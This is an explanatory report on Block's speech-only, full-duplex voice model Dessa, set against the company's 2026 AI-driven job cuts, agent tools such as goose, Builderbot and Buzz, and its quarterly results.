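# Why the payments company Block built its own voice model, Dessa

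## What did Block release in October 2026, and who made it?

Dessa is an AI model that holds spoken conversations. Block, the American company behind the payment services Square and Cash App, presented it on 23 October 2026. *Dessa*, the web page for the release, includes recordings of people chatting with the model, with laughter, hesitations and interruptions. Block says its researchers trained Dessa only on recorded human conversation, without any text, and did not start from an existing model. If that is true, Dessa differs from most voice assistants, which depend on text at some stage.

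Jack Dorsey, who also co-founded Twitter, co-founded Block and runs it as chairman and "Block Head", its title for chief executive. The company was called Square until 2021, according to Caffier (2026) in *Check Out the Many Uncanny, Human-ish Voices From Block's New AI Model*. Square is now the part of Block that serves merchants, with card readers, tills and the software behind them. Consumers use Cash App to send money, pay with a debit card, borrow and buy bitcoin. Afterpay, which lets shoppers pay in instalments, joined Block in 2022 for a reported $13.9 billion in stock, according to AI Engineer's *Your AI Agent Isn't an Engineer*. Block also owns Tidal, a music-streaming service.

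Cash App, Block's consumer business, brings in most of the company's gross profit (revenue minus the direct cost of earning it). In the third quarter of 2026, Cash App accounted for $2.07 billion of the $3.24 billion total, and Square for $1.16 billion. These figures come from Block's letter to shareholders, as reported by the Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒 in *Block第三季比特幣毛利年減5成 Cash App降費拖累、全年財測上調* (2026). The report also puts Cash App's active users at 60 million in September and Square's payments for the quarter at $76.4 billion. Shaju and Srivastava (2026), in *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*, credited Cash App and steady consumer spending for the rise in earnings. Owen Jennings, Block's business lead, said that the fourth quarter would be the first with direct revenue from AI tools.

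### How a machine holds a conversation

Suppose a customer calls a bakery and a machine answers. The customer asks to move an order to Saturday, pauses for a second, sighs, and then says, "No, sorry, Sunday."

Many voice assistants would handle this call with a cascaded voice system, a chain of three models. A speech recogniser turns the customer's words into text, a language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. The system usually treats silence as the sign that the customer has finished, so a one-second gap may make it start confirming Saturday just as the customer says Sunday. Making it wait longer would delay every reply in every call. The sigh is lost at the first step because the recogniser passes on little besides words, so the language model writes the same bright confirmation it would write for a customer in a good mood. The Decoder's *Nvidia open sources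 PersonaPlex a voice AI that listens and talks* attributes the robotic feel and unnatural pauses of older assistants to this step-by-step design, but adds that the design lets a company easily choose the voice and the role.

A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio directly, so the same model that receives the sigh also produces the answer and can give it a gentler tone. The timing may be no better, though. Many speech-to-speech models still take turns listening and speaking, and these can treat the customer's pause as the end of the sentence, just as the chain did.

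Full-duplex models deal with the timing by listening and speaking at the same time, as people do on a telephone. A typical one processes sound in short slices, taking in a slice of the customer's audio while putting out a slice of its own, which is often silence. When the customer pauses, it might say "mm-hm" and keep listening. This is a backchannel, a short sound or word that shows attention without taking the turn. Backchannels are hard for a turn-taking system even in principle, because they belong in the middle of someone else's turn. A full-duplex model can also stop mid-sentence if it has already started talking about Saturday when the correction comes.

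Dessa is both speech-to-speech and full-duplex, but neither property is new. When NVIDIA presented its own full-duplex model, PersonaPlex, it traced the ability to listen and speak at once to Moshi, an earlier model from the French lab Kyutai. Block claims that Dessa's training is new because the company did not build it around a language model already trained on a large part of the internet. A model built that way can get most of its command of language from text, even if it takes in and produces sound.

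### The model and the recordings

Block says that, as far as it knows, Dessa is the first AI that can hold a realistic live conversation after training only on human speech. This careful wording allows for earlier speech-only models that could not converse in real time, and for earlier conversational models that used text. Dorsey was less careful on the social network X, where he called Dessa "the most authentic full-duplex speech model ever built". *The robotic voice was a safety feature. Now it's gone* (Croucher, 2026) quotes this line, which also appears on the release page. Block offers no measure of authenticity, so nobody can check this claim.

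Block says it trained the model on one NVIDIA GB200 NVL72, a cabinet that links 72 graphics processors to work as a single machine. This equipment is expensive, but it is very small compared with the clusters on which the leading AI companies train their text models. Once trained, Dessa runs on a MacBook Pro with Apple's M4 Max chip or better, and takes less than a second to produce a second of speech. A full-duplex model has to be that fast, or it would fall further behind the conversation with every sentence. That speed alone doesn't determine how quickly Dessa reacts when a person stops talking or cuts in, and Block gives no figure for that delay.

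Block also says that Dessa learned language from hundreds of times fewer words than a large language model needs, and that each spoken word takes up thousands of times more bytes than the same word in writing. The two ratios are easy to mix up. The News International's *Block's Dessa AI voice model learned to talk without text* (2026) reported "thousands of times fewer words", which overstates Block's claim by about a factor of ten.

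Six recordings accompany the text. In one, a person forgets the title of a film and Dessa supplies it. In another, Dessa gasps at an anniversary surprise and then sounds close to tears. A third is a conversation about the release, in which Dessa laughs mid-sentence and speaks louder on request. Two others feature life advice and a demonstration of the voice's range in pitch and speed. The last pairs Dessa with GPT-Live-1, the model behind ChatGPT's live voice mode, and notes that GPT-Live-1's developer has neither reviewed nor endorsed Dessa. Block says the clips are live, nobody steers the model, and Dessa determines its own words, timing, voice and personality. Block added the subtitles afterwards.

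Ragavan Thurairatnam, who leads the project, posted more clips on X, and two that Caffier describes are more revealing than the polished ones. In the first, a Block intern plays a guessing game with the model. Dessa names the object she is thinking of on the first try, twice in a row, but then keeps guessing after she tells it that it won. In the second, a different voice complains of being tired after a day of picking produce and talks about its newborn son, though Dessa has neither a job nor a son. A model that imitates recordings of people might well talk like this, since the people in the recordings had jobs and children. The clip also fits Block's statement that the model chooses its own personality.

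The demonstrations show that the voice can sound human. Caffier called it uncannily so, and thought ChatGPT sounded robotic by comparison. But Croucher describes the demonstrations as hand-picked, and The News International points out that they all came from Block. Selected clips show how well a model can perform, but not how often it performs that well. The guessing game counts slightly in Block's favour, because a company determined to hide every flaw would have withheld it.

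### Who could use it

Block calls the release a research preview, an early showing of a model before it becomes a product. The public could listen to recordings, but only a small group of AI safety researchers could talk with the model. Block wanted them to look for risks that its own team had not anticipated.

Reports differ slightly on how far Block had got in giving researchers early access. Caffier wrote that the team had already granted it, while EconoTimes' *Block Limits Dessa Early Access to AI Safety Researchers* (2026) said the company had opened it. Block itself wrote "We're giving" and invited interested researchers to get in touch, which suggests that it was still choosing them. It did not name any of the researchers. EconoTimes also noted that the project page gives no date for a public release.

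Block does not appear to have widened access since. Press coverage in November mentions no public version, technical paper or release of the model's weights, the learned numbers others would need to run it. On 18 November, 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), a Taiwanese survey of Block's AI business, mentioned Dessa only as a duplex voice model that the company had made public at the end of October. The press could, however, have missed a paper posted quietly to a research archive. In the same article, Dorsey praises open source as the best way to attract outside developers and prove a technology's worth. Dessa would be easy to share that way, since according to Block it already runs on a laptop.

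### What Block has not disclosed

The page leaves out most of what a technical paper would contain:

- The size of the model. Block gives no parameter count (parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets). The laptop claim allows a rough ceiling. Apple sold M4 Max laptops with between 36 and 128 gigabytes of memory, and at two bytes per parameter, a common format, the smallest of them could hold about 18 billion parameters with no room left for anything else. Compression would raise that figure. This is an inference from the hardware, and the true number may be far lower.
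- The amount of training data. "Hundreds of times fewer words" is a ratio without a base, since Block does not say which language model it has in mind or how many hours of sound the words fill.
- The source of the recordings. Block has not said whose conversations it used, whether it bought, collected or commissioned them, or whether the speakers agreed. The privacy notice on the page covers people who visit the website. It does not deal with people whose voices went into the model.
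- The architecture, which would include the way Dessa breaks sound into units that a model can predict and the way it keeps its own voice apart from the other speaker's.
- Test scores of any kind. There are no benchmark results, no blind listening tests and no error rates.
- The length of the training run. One cabinet of processors for a week and one cabinet for a year are very different budgets.

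Several of these gaps bear on the central claim that the model was trained only on speech. Text can influence a speech model indirectly. A developer might use automatic transcripts to pick out the clearest training recordings, or compress the sound with a tool that somebody else trained with the help of text. Block's statement that it used no text and no pretrained models would seem to rule both out, and there is no particular reason to doubt it. Still, without a description of the data and the method, no outsider has confirmed the claim. Listening to the released recordings cannot settle it, because a model derived from one trained on text could sound the same.

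### The team

The model is named after Dessa, a Toronto machine-learning startup that Stephen Piron, Eric Kin-Ho Lee, Vince Wong and Thurairatnam founded in 2016 as DeepLearni.ng. Thurairatnam was its head of machine learning, according to BetaKit's *Toronto machine learning startup Dessa acquired by Square* (2020). Dessa built applications for large corporate clients and, over time, tools for other developers. Outside the industry, it was known for its work on synthetic media. In 2019 it published an imitation of the podcaster Joe Rogan's voice, and it also released software for detecting deepfakes, which are fabricated audio or video of real people.

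Square, now Block, announced its purchase of Dessa on 7 February 2020. BetaKit reported that the parties did not disclose the terms. Dessa was best known for its work on deepfakes, which VentureBeat mentioned in its headline, *Square acquires deepfakes research firm Dessa Labs for an undisclosed sum*. Square (2020) gave a broader reason for the purchase: it wanted more machine-learning skill, which it expected to use in areas such as customer engagement and risk management. It also devoted a full paragraph to deepfakes, which it described as a growing fraud threat to businesses of all kinds, and called it timely to have a team with experience in the field. The engineers stayed in Toronto, and Square planned no immediate changes for their products or customers.

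That announcement does not mention generating speech, but Block says the team has built generative speech models for more than eight years, so the work would have started no later than October 2018, at least fifteen months before Square bought the startup. Block also says the team has built deep-learning models since 2012, four years before the startup existed, so that date presumably refers to some members' earlier work. If the team worked on speech continuously, it spent most of those eight years inside a payments company. Block has not said when it set up the present lab or what the group produced in between.

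The lab describes itself as very small. Block credits twelve people, ten of whom worked there at the time of the release: Thurairatnam, the lead; six researchers (Louay Hazami, Hashiam Kadhim, Qi (Alex) Liu, Rayhane Mama, Aydin Polat and Marc Tyndel); three interns (Cara Ji, Jibran Iqbal Shah and Dvir Zagury-Grynbaum); and two former interns (Aryan Sharma and Olivia Yan). Thurairatnam is the only one of the startup's four co-founders on the list. Block says that former members of the startup founded the lab, but does not say which of the others listed came from the startup, or whether colleagues elsewhere in the company helped with data or engineering. The group reports directly to Dorsey, not through Square or Cash App.

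## How did Block reorganise around AI in 2026?

When Block presented Dessa in October, it had about 4,000 fewer employees than at the start of the year. Dorsey had announced the cut on 26 February 2026, arguing that with new AI tools a much smaller company could do more. Dessa fits that argument, since a lab of about a dozen people built it. But Block had been cutting jobs since 2024, and much of its growth in 2026 came from consumer loans.

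### From 10,000 employees to 6,000

In early February, news reports described dismissals connected with Block's annual performance reviews. According to Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026), Block had been restructuring since 2024, while its share price lagged, and had cut jobs in repeated rounds, often as part of those reviews.

The next cut was far larger. In Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*, Dorsey wrote that the company would shrink from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000. More than 4,000 would either leave or enter consultation, which some countries require before employers can make people redundant. Dorsey called this a reduction of nearly half, though it is about 41% of the 10,205 full-time employees Block had at the end of 2025.

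Parameter, a financial news site, reported that departing employees would get 20 weeks of base pay (more for long service), six months of health care and $5,000 for personal expenses. They could also keep their company devices, and their share awards would keep vesting until the end of May. Terms outside the United States varied. Block expected the restructuring to cost between $450 million and $500 million. 商傳媒 later put the cost at about $495 million, or roughly $120,000 for each person who left.

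Block's gross profit in the last quarter of 2025 was 24% higher than a year earlier, and Dorsey denied on X that trouble had prompted the cut, Banking Dive reported. He argued that AI tools had changed what it takes to build and run a company. Block could already see a much smaller team doing more and doing it better, he wrote, and the tools were improving faster every week. He expected most companies to reach the same conclusion within a year and make similar changes. He would rather act early, by choice, than react later under pressure.

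That last step is the reason for cutting so deeply at once. A company whose tools only help its staff could let numbers fall gradually as people left. Dorsey chose a headcount that depended, at least partly, on the tools getting better. Bloomberg reported that Block described the move as a bet on AI changing the future of labour productivity, which is a more modest claim than saying AI had already taken over the work of 4,000 people. In making his case, Dorsey gave no figure for how much work it had taken over.

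Dorsey said AI would be central to how the smaller company made decisions, managed risk, built products and served customers. Block would concentrate on the financial capabilities it offers, the interfaces that deliver them, software that advises customers before they ask, and an "intelligence model" to coordinate its own operations. Because a company of the new size would have no excuse for being slow, Dorsey also promised faster decisions.

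Dorsey's forecast about other companies runs until late February 2027. Even then, it will be hard to judge whether he was right, because he did not say what counts as a similar change. For example, it is unclear whether a company that cuts 5% of its staff and mentions AI in the announcement would qualify.

Investors liked the plan, and Block's shares jumped 31%, according to Parameter. The jump is weak evidence for Dorsey's explanation, because lower costs raise expected profits whether software has replaced the departing employees or the company never needed so many of them. Block also raised its 2026 profit forecast in the same letter, which makes it harder to tell how much of the jump came from the job cuts.

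### What goose and Builderbot do

The first tool behind Dorsey's argument is goose, an open-source agent that Block began developing in early 2024. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using software tools, and goose connects a language model to those tools. If an engineer asks it to fix a fault in a checkout page, for example, goose passes the instruction to the model, which might request a file. It returns the file's contents, the model proposes an edit, and goose makes the edit and runs a test. This repeats until the test passes or the engineer steps in. The program works with language models from different suppliers, so Block can change models without rebuilding it.

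Builderbot works across all of Block's software. In a large codebase, a small edit can break distant code that the person making it has never seen. Block's *Q1 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) describes Builderbot as checking for this by comparing each proposed change with a broader view of the company's systems. Block said that in early April Builderbot was also making 15% of production code changes (edits to the software that customers use) almost entirely by itself, with people stepping in only to decide whether a change should go live.

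Block reported a much higher figure for review, saying that AI tools, including Builderbot, reviewed more than 90% of requests to change production code over two weeks in early April. Engineers normally review one another's code, checking each proposed change for faults before it joins the main codebase. An AI review may replace a colleague's review or be an extra check before it, so we can't tell from the 90% figure how much human work disappeared. The 15% figure is better evidence of replacement, though people did more than give final approval on the other 85% of changes.

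In August, Block's *Q2 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reported that agentic AI "helped write and review nearly all" production code changes in June. This isn't comparable with the 15% figure from April, which covers only changes that Builderbot made with almost no human involvement. The August figure covers any change to which AI contributed. If an engineer writes 200 lines and an agent adds ten and checks the result, the change counts only towards the August figure. Block may well have automated much more of its coding between April and June, but the letter's statement doesn't measure that.

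Two other April figures look more like measures of output, and both are encouraging, with some complications. Block said that production code changes per engineer had risen more than 2.5-fold since January, and that incidents following a change were over 70% less frequent in the first quarter than a year earlier.

Changes per engineer would have risen even if the total number of changes had stayed flat, because many engineers had presumably left in between. If engineers left at the same rate as the company's staff overall, 41%, a flat total would mean about 70% more changes per engineer. The 2.5-fold rise per engineer would then mean roughly one and a half times as many changes in total, which would still be striking after such a large cut. But a change can be anything from a corrected typo to a new lending product, and agents make small changes quick to produce, so the count may have grown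 faster than the amount of useful work.

Nearly two-thirds of the first quarter had passed when Dorsey announced the cuts, so much of the fall in incidents came while Block still had its larger workforce. Block credits the fall to a wider effort to make its systems reliable as well as its investment in AI. It also said that incident rates kept improving in the two months after the announcement, which is some evidence against the fear that a smaller staff would immediately cause more incidents.

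According to VectorShift's summary of the first-quarter earnings call, Block's management acknowledged that a surge in AI-generated code had made reviewing and merging changes more of a burden, but said it had since worked through the problem. The extra burden may help to explain why Block put so much effort into automated review.

### AI or too many employees?

The obvious rival explanation for the job cuts is that Block had hired too many people. According to Parameter, its headcount more than tripled from roughly 3,835 in 2019 to a peak of approximately 13,000 in 2023. Some of that growth came from acquisitions such as Afterpay, and Block also needed staff to start lending to consumers and selling bitcoin. But by the end of 2025, it had already lost about 2,800 people, over a fifth of its peak workforce. The February cut left just under 6,000, still over 50% more than in 2019.

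On this account, Block could have made large cuts without AI because some of the work was duplicated or not worth doing. Dorsey says the work still needs doing, but a smaller team can do it with AI. Both explanations can be true of the same company, or even the same department. A manager who has long suspected that a team is too big may feel able to halve it only when a new tool could help the remaining staff if the cut proves too deep.

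Dorsey denied that Block was in trouble, and the results support him on its finances. But a profitable company can still employ more people than it needs, and good results make severance easier to pay for, so his denial does not settle whether AI was the real reason for the cuts. The lagging share price does not show that AI was a pretext either. It gave Dorsey a reason to cut costs, but he could also have believed what he wrote about the tools.

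In Dorsey's favour, Block had been developing goose for two years before the layoffs, and the company says that by early April every employee was using AI tools at work. The effects may also extend beyond engineering. Quartr's *Block (XYZ) Investor update summary* lists better automation of customer support among the benefits that Block attributes to its new way of working, but gives no estimate of how many support jobs this replaced.

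The scale of the cut is harder to explain mainly by AI. Five weeks after Block announced that it would remove about 41% of its staff, its most advanced coding tool was making 15% of production code changes almost on its own. Writing code is only part of an engineer's job, and a payments company also needs people to handle disputes, comply with financial rules and sell to merchants. AI assistance short of full automation would close some of the gap, perhaps a lot of it. But Block had already been shrinking for more than two years and probably also had room to shrink further. Most plausibly, over-hiring made a deep cut possible, and Dorsey made it so deep and sudden because of AI.

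### Results since the cuts

Block's results rule out the prediction that losing so many people at once would quickly cripple the business. The table gives results for the first three quarters of 2026, with the change from a year earlier in brackets. Figures for the first two quarters come from Block's letters, some calculated by subtracting one quarter from the half-year total. Third-quarter figures come from press reports by Shaju and Srivastava, 品傳媒 and 商傳媒, and from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026).

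| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross profit | $2.91bn (+27%) | $3.17bn (+25%) | $3.24bn (+22%) |
| Adjusted operating income | $728m (+56%) | $864m (+57%) | $923m (+92%) |
| Product development spending | $1,039m (+37%) | $609m (−16%) | $636m (−11%) |
| Losses on payments, loans and other consumer credit | $500m (+195%) | $585m (+99%) | $602m (+66%) |
| Legal, restructuring and other charges | $743m | $365m | $435m |

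Adjusted operating income is the profit from running the business before costs that Block treats as exceptional, mainly those in the last row. In the second quarter, it rose 57%, but operating income after all costs fell from $484 million to $447 million. For the third quarter, subtracting the charges and the usual write-downs on past acquisitions from the adjusted figure leaves about $440 million, only slightly more than the $409 million a year earlier.

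Most of these charges, which total about $1.5 billion over the three quarters, have little to do with the job cuts. The restructuring cost about $495 million. Legal matters account for much of the rest, and 24/7 Wall St. attributes most of the third-quarter charges to them. *Block Surges 16% on Earnings Beat and Raised Outlook* (Moadel, 2026) also mentions a pending settlement with the US Department of Justice. The adjusted figure is better for judging the reorganisation because legal costs don't show whether AI can do an employee's job, though shareholders still have to pay them.

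Savings from AI coding tools should be easiest to see in product development spending. This spending jumped in the first quarter because it included about $380 million of exceptional costs, mostly from the restructuring. Without those costs it would have fallen 9%, and it did fall in the next two quarters. When development spending fell and gross profit rose in the third quarter, 商傳媒 took this as a sign that AI and automation were making up for the staff who had left.

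The figures don't establish that conclusion. Development spending fell by 16% and then 11%, while the workforce shrank by 41%. Block may have cut other departments more heavily or kept its best-paid engineers, and AI tools cost money too. Lower spending alone doesn't show that AI did the work of the employees who left. We would also need to know how much useful work Block got for its money and what it stopped doing.

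### Why growth in lending cannot settle the question

Gross profit rose mainly because Cash App lends more. Its main loan product, Borrow, gives customers small, short-term loans, often to cover expenses until payday. In the second quarter, just over half of the increase in Block's gross profit came from Cash App's financial services, and Block credits Borrow with most of the growth in those services. In the third quarter, consumer lending grew 40% to $19 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.

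A lender can grow this way without many more employees, with or without new AI tools, by offering loans to more of its existing customers, raising their limits and putting more money into the business. Block put $1.8 billion into expanding its lending products in the year to June. It says it has used machine learning for over fifteen years for tasks such as fraud detection and underwriting, which includes deciding who gets loans. That technology predates goose and did not take over the work of the people who left in February.

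Most of the acceleration in Block's growth also came before the cuts. Gross profit growth rose from 9% in the first quarter of 2025 to 24% in the fourth, while the company still had over 10,000 employees. Borrow lending more than tripled in that final quarter. Overall gross profit growth reached 27% in the first quarter of 2026 and has slowed slightly since. Nobody can say what would have happened if the 4,000 employees had stayed.

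Gross profit can also make a growing lender look better than it is, because Block deducts bad loans further down its accounts. Subtracting losses on payments, loans and other consumer credit lowers growth from 25% to about 15% in the second quarter and from 22% to about 15% in the third. These lower figures may understate growth a little. Block now classes most of its new loans as held for investment instead of for sale, and American accounting rules require lenders to record expected losses on such loans at the start, which can bring losses forward. Block attributed the increase in losses mainly to higher loan volumes and said that loss rates on Borrow remained healthy. In November its finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, told Shaju and Srivastava that repayment was strong.

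Adjusted operating income does include these losses, and 24/7 Wall St. attributes its 92% rise in the third quarter almost entirely to Cash App's lending. That understates the effect of the savings, judging by the second quarter, for which Block published a full breakdown. Adjusted operating income rose by $314 million from a year earlier. Gross profit grew by about $630 million, but Block lost $291 million more on payments and credit and spent $134 million more on marketing, sales and administration. Lower development spending, excluding exceptional items, contributed $111 million, about a third of the final increase. So the reorganisation did make a real difference to profit, but adjusted operating income would still have risen by 37% without that saving.

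Square, the merchant business, is a better test in one respect, because it depends less on consumer loans. Its gross profit growth rose from 7% in the last quarter of 2025 to 14% in the third quarter of 2026, when Block had far fewer employees. This is probably the most favourable evidence for Dorsey in the results. But it too has another possible explanation. In the first quarter, Block expanded the field sales team that visits shops and restaurants, despite mass layoffs that year, and new outside sales partners were bringing in merchants faster than it had expected.

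Even perfect results would not settle the dispute over the cuts, because Block would have kept growing at a lower cost whether AI had replaced the work of the 4,000 or much of that work had been unnecessary. Telling the two explanations apart would take evidence from inside the company, such as which teams shrank, which tasks agents took over and which tasks stopped. It would also take time, since weaknesses in areas such as security or compliance can stay hidden for years.

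Most of the AI-driven growth Dorsey promised has yet to appear. Block had no direct revenue from its AI tools in the first three quarters, and its reported growth came from payments, loans and its other existing businesses. Shaju and Srivastava reported that Block expects its AI investments to help sustain growth and now forecasts gross profit of $14.52 billion for 2027. That would be a 15% increase, compared with the 22% it expects for 2026.

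## Why would a payments company build a voice model?

Block gives three reasons for building Dessa: curiosity, better understanding between people and AI, and safety. None concerns payments or profit. Earlier in the year, Dorsey set out his plans for AI in a long essay and a letter to shareholders. He wrote about running a company and serving its customers, and did not mention a voice model. Any commercial reason for Dessa is therefore an inference, though some are better supported than others.

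### Curiosity, understanding and safety

Block's first reason for building Dessa was curiosity, and it also calls the project "fun". Babies learn to talk before they can read, and the researchers wanted to see whether a model could do the same. The comparison is loose, because a baby also sees what people are talking about and gets a response when it babbles, while Dessa had only recordings. Block also lists questions for other researchers, such as how efficiently a speech-only model learns facts compared with one trained on text, and how quickly it could learn another language.

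Curiosity best explains the oddest thing about Dessa, which is that it learned without text. A company that only wanted a good voice assistant would probably start with a language model and train it to listen and speak. Block made its model learn everything from sound, which it describes as "brutal". Block does blame text for making voice AI stilted, and a commercial lab that agreed might accept the difficulty. But Block's complaint is mainly about systems that turn speech into text and discard the rest, which a speech-to-speech model built on a language model doesn't have to do.

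Block's second reason is that a transcript leaves out how the words were spoken. Its example is a speaker who denies having said that a woman stole some code. Stress on "I" suggests that somebody else said it, and stress on "she" suggests a different thief, but the written words are the same. This is a sound objection to cascaded voice systems. Block also writes that the most powerful AIs "can't hear how you feel", which is too sweeping if it includes speech-to-speech models. Those models receive the tone along with the words, although they may use it poorly.

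The recordings also don't show how well Dessa understands emotion, as opposed to expressing it. In the anniversary clip, the words alone might have prompted the gasp and the tearful voice. A better test would be to say the same sentence cheerfully, flatly and through tears, and see whether the replies differ in sensible ways. Block has published no such test. Several rival products control emotion with tags, written cues that specify how the model should sound. *Block推出全双工AI语音模型Dessa* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes it as unclear whether Dessa depends on something similar.

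Block makes a serious safety argument despite the joking tone of its release. It points out that AI is becoming more powerful and independent but still detects almost no emotion. Its example is a voice assistant that doesn't notice its user is in severe pain and carries on as normal. Similarly, if a man who has just had a fall rings his dentist and says in a strained voice, "I'm all right, I just need to cancel tomorrow," an assistant working from a transcript would simply cancel the appointment. A receptionist would probably ask what was wrong. Mistakes like this matter more as machines take more calls with no person listening, so Block is right that failing to detect emotion can be dangerous.

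After hearing the strain, the assistant must also judge that something is wrong and do something useful, such as asking a question or getting a person to help. If it is too quick to react, it will treat hoarse or flat voices as emergencies. Block's recordings do not show how Dessa would handle either problem.

Safety doesn't require a human-sounding voice either. A developer could add a distress detector to an ordinary cascaded system and keep its plainly synthetic voice. Safety is a good reason to build a machine that notices emotion, but curiosity and the wish for more natural conversation better explain building one that laughs, gasps and complains of being tired.

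All three reasons are plausible motives for a small research group, but they explain less well why a listed payments company funds the group. Dorsey's own plans explain that better.

### Dorsey's plan to run Block on AI

On 31 March 2026, nearly five weeks after he announced the job cuts, Dorsey gave his fullest account of what he wants Block to become. In *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, he and Roelof Botha argue that AI can replace much of what a company's hierarchy does. Botha is a venture capitalist at Sequoia, which published the essay. He is also on Block's board, according to *Jack Dorsey*, Sequoia's page for a podcast with both men, so he is hardly a neutral observer.

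They argue that one person can effectively lead between three and eight others, so a large organisation needs layers of managers. The Roman army put eight soldiers in a tent group, eighty men in a century and about 5,000 in a legion, with a commander at each level who passed reports up and orders down. Dorsey and Botha think companies still work in much the same way, and that every added layer slows the flow of information. They suggest AI could carry that information instead, by keeping an up-to-date picture of the whole business. Block's employees work remotely, so their plans, decisions and code already exist as records that a model can read.

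The company they describe has four parts, a fuller version of the plan that Dorsey sketched in February:

- Capabilities, such as payments, lending and payroll.
- A "world model", which combines a picture of the company's own operations with a picture of each customer, built from transactions.
- An "intelligence layer", which combines capabilities into an offer for a particular customer.
- Interfaces, such as Square and Cash App, through which the offer reaches that customer.

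In their example, a restaurant is heading into a seasonal dip of a kind already in the model's data. The intelligence layer puts together a short-term loan, adjusts the repayments and offers it to the owner before she looks for one, without a product manager having planned the offer.

People would fill three kinds of role. Specialists would build and run the system, others would each take charge of a particular problem for a set period, such as 90 days, and "player-coaches" would develop their colleagues' skills while still doing technical work. Munis (2026) summed this up as a forecast that middle management will disappear completely, which may be a little strong, because managers also set priorities, settle disputes and judge people's work, and the second and third roles keep some of those duties under new names. Dorsey and Botha say that Block is at an early stage and that parts of the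 plan will probably break before they work.

Speech does not appear in the scheme. The most obvious place for Dessa would be among the interfaces, which Dorsey and Botha call important but "not where the value is created". A more interesting fit is with a weakness they admit, that people can sense things the model can't, including trust and "the feeling in a room". A system that noticed a shopkeeper's hesitation would narrow that gap a little, but they don't propose one. With customers, they put more faith in what people do with their money than in what they say, and they call money "the most honest signal in the world".

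### Selling the tools

Dorsey also wants to sell software that Block first built for itself. The main example is Buzz, an open-source workspace that Block released on 21 July 2026. Like Slack, the workplace chat service, it has channels, threads, direct messages and voice, but it also stores code. According to PYMNTS's *Dorsey’s Block Turns AI Agents Into Real Employees* (2026), Dorsey said Block built Buzz to depend less on Slack and on GitHub, where many companies keep their code.

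Buzz gives each agent its own account, permissions and cryptographic keys, which work like a signature that others can check. In most chat tools, an agent borrows a person's account, so colleagues can't easily tell which of the two did something. Buzz's agents can post messages, review code and run automated tasks that somebody has approved (Constantin, 2026, *Jack Dorsey’s Block takes on Slack with Buzz*). Their identities use Nostr, an open protocol that no single company controls. The agents can run on Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or Block's own goose.

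In August a shareholder asked how Block would make money from software it gives away. According to Dolphin Research's *Block (Trans): Guidance raised, but Q4 growth eases to mid-teens* (2026), a condensed transcript of the earnings call, Block intended to charge for Buzz but had not decided how. It already offered a hosted version, which it runs for customers. Management also called "agents that can transact" a natural direction for Buzz. That remark is the call's best explanation of why a payments company would make a chat tool, since an agent that buys supplies needs a way to pay.

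The commercial platform, Builderlab, followed in November. It builds on Buzz and offers other businesses agents they can customise with plug-ins. At the launch in San Francisco, Dorsey said Block had made the software because it needed it, and had opened it up because the opportunity was much bigger than Block, 商傳媒 reported. He had already been telling other companies they could copy Block's reorganisation, according to *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* (Adams, 2026). Builderlab would let Block sell them the tools to do so.

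Paul Gillin, an editor at the technology site SiliconANGLE, described the business model as the classic one for open source, in which the software is free and customers pay for the convenience of a hosted service. *Block Builderlab Launch Event 2026* (Faye, 2026) also reports his remark that Block said little about commercialisation at the event.

Block expects its AI tools to bring in their first direct revenue in the fourth quarter, according to Owen Jennings. Shaju and Srivastava reported his forecast for Reuters. 品傳媒 also carried it but credited Reuters, so it isn't independent confirmation. The quarter doesn't end until 31 December, and neither report gives an amount or names a product. Builderlab is the most likely source of the revenue, followed by Managerbot, an assistant for Square's merchants. In August, management said merchants were especially willing to pay for Managerbot's help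 with scheduling and inventory. Dessa is a very unlikely source because only a few researchers could use it.

AI tools will probably add little to Block's gross profit at first. Block forecasts gross profit of $3.32 billion for the fourth quarter, so even $30 million from these tools would be less than 1% of the total.

### How small is the bet?

Dessa cost very little by Block's standards. Block has not published the lab's budget, so this estimate is a generous guess. If each of the lab's ten people costs $1 million a year, including shares and benefits, which is surely too much for the three interns, the staff cost $2.5 million a quarter. Charging the full $4 million for the cabinet of NVIDIA processors to the same quarter brings the total to $6.5 million, or about 1% of the $636 million that Block spent on product development in the third quarter.

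This estimate leaves out electricity, failed experiments, any recordings Block bought and the team's earlier years of work. If the true cost were five times higher, it would still be about 5% of one quarter's spending, and the lab would have spread it over a much longer period.

A project this cheap doesn't need a detailed business plan. Dorsey could pay for it because he found it interesting, or because it had a small chance of a large return, and shareholders would never notice the cost in the accounts. So Block may not have had a firm commercial purpose, even though it is a company.

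On the other hand, Dorsey cut more than 4,000 jobs in 2026, and he either kept this lab through the cuts or set it up afterwards. The researchers also report directly to him. Both facts suggest that he values the work, although the direct reporting is weaker evidence because Block is trying to remove the management layers between him and its staff.

### Why build a model instead of renting one?

Dorsey thinks Block should not build its own models for most purposes. In his August letter to shareholders, he wrote that Block had not tied goose to one supplier because "betting on a single lab means inheriting its ceiling". Block's other AI tools can also use models from different suppliers, because they all reach their models through one internal platform. "To us the models are interchangeable," he wrote. He wanted Block to own the customer data, the distribution and the "harness", the software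 around a model that gives it tools and instructions.

Management described the same policy on the August call. Block uses production data to score models on quality and cost, then sends each task to a suitable one. Dolphin Research also records the view that most knowledge work doesn't need the most advanced model. Block can use an open-source model where one is good enough.

A payments company has little reason to train a model it could rent from several suppliers, least of all by a method that makes the job harder. But Block believes that nobody else has a conversational model trained purely on speech. It could therefore treat text models as interchangeable and rent them, while still having a reason to build Dessa.

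The August letter contains a precedent. Dorsey recalls that Square's founders needed a card reader that worked with early smartphones. Instead of relying on other companies, they learned about chips, power consumption and manufacturing, and the reader then brought in customers. He says Block repeatedly looks for "a hard capability owned end to end that converts directly into growth". His latest example is Cash App Tags, small objects with a payment chip inside, which sold out within hours of each launch.

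Dessa was hard to make, and Block built it in-house. Block's card reader solved a problem that merchants already had, but Block announced no product, price or customer with Dessa. The model has not yet led to any growth.

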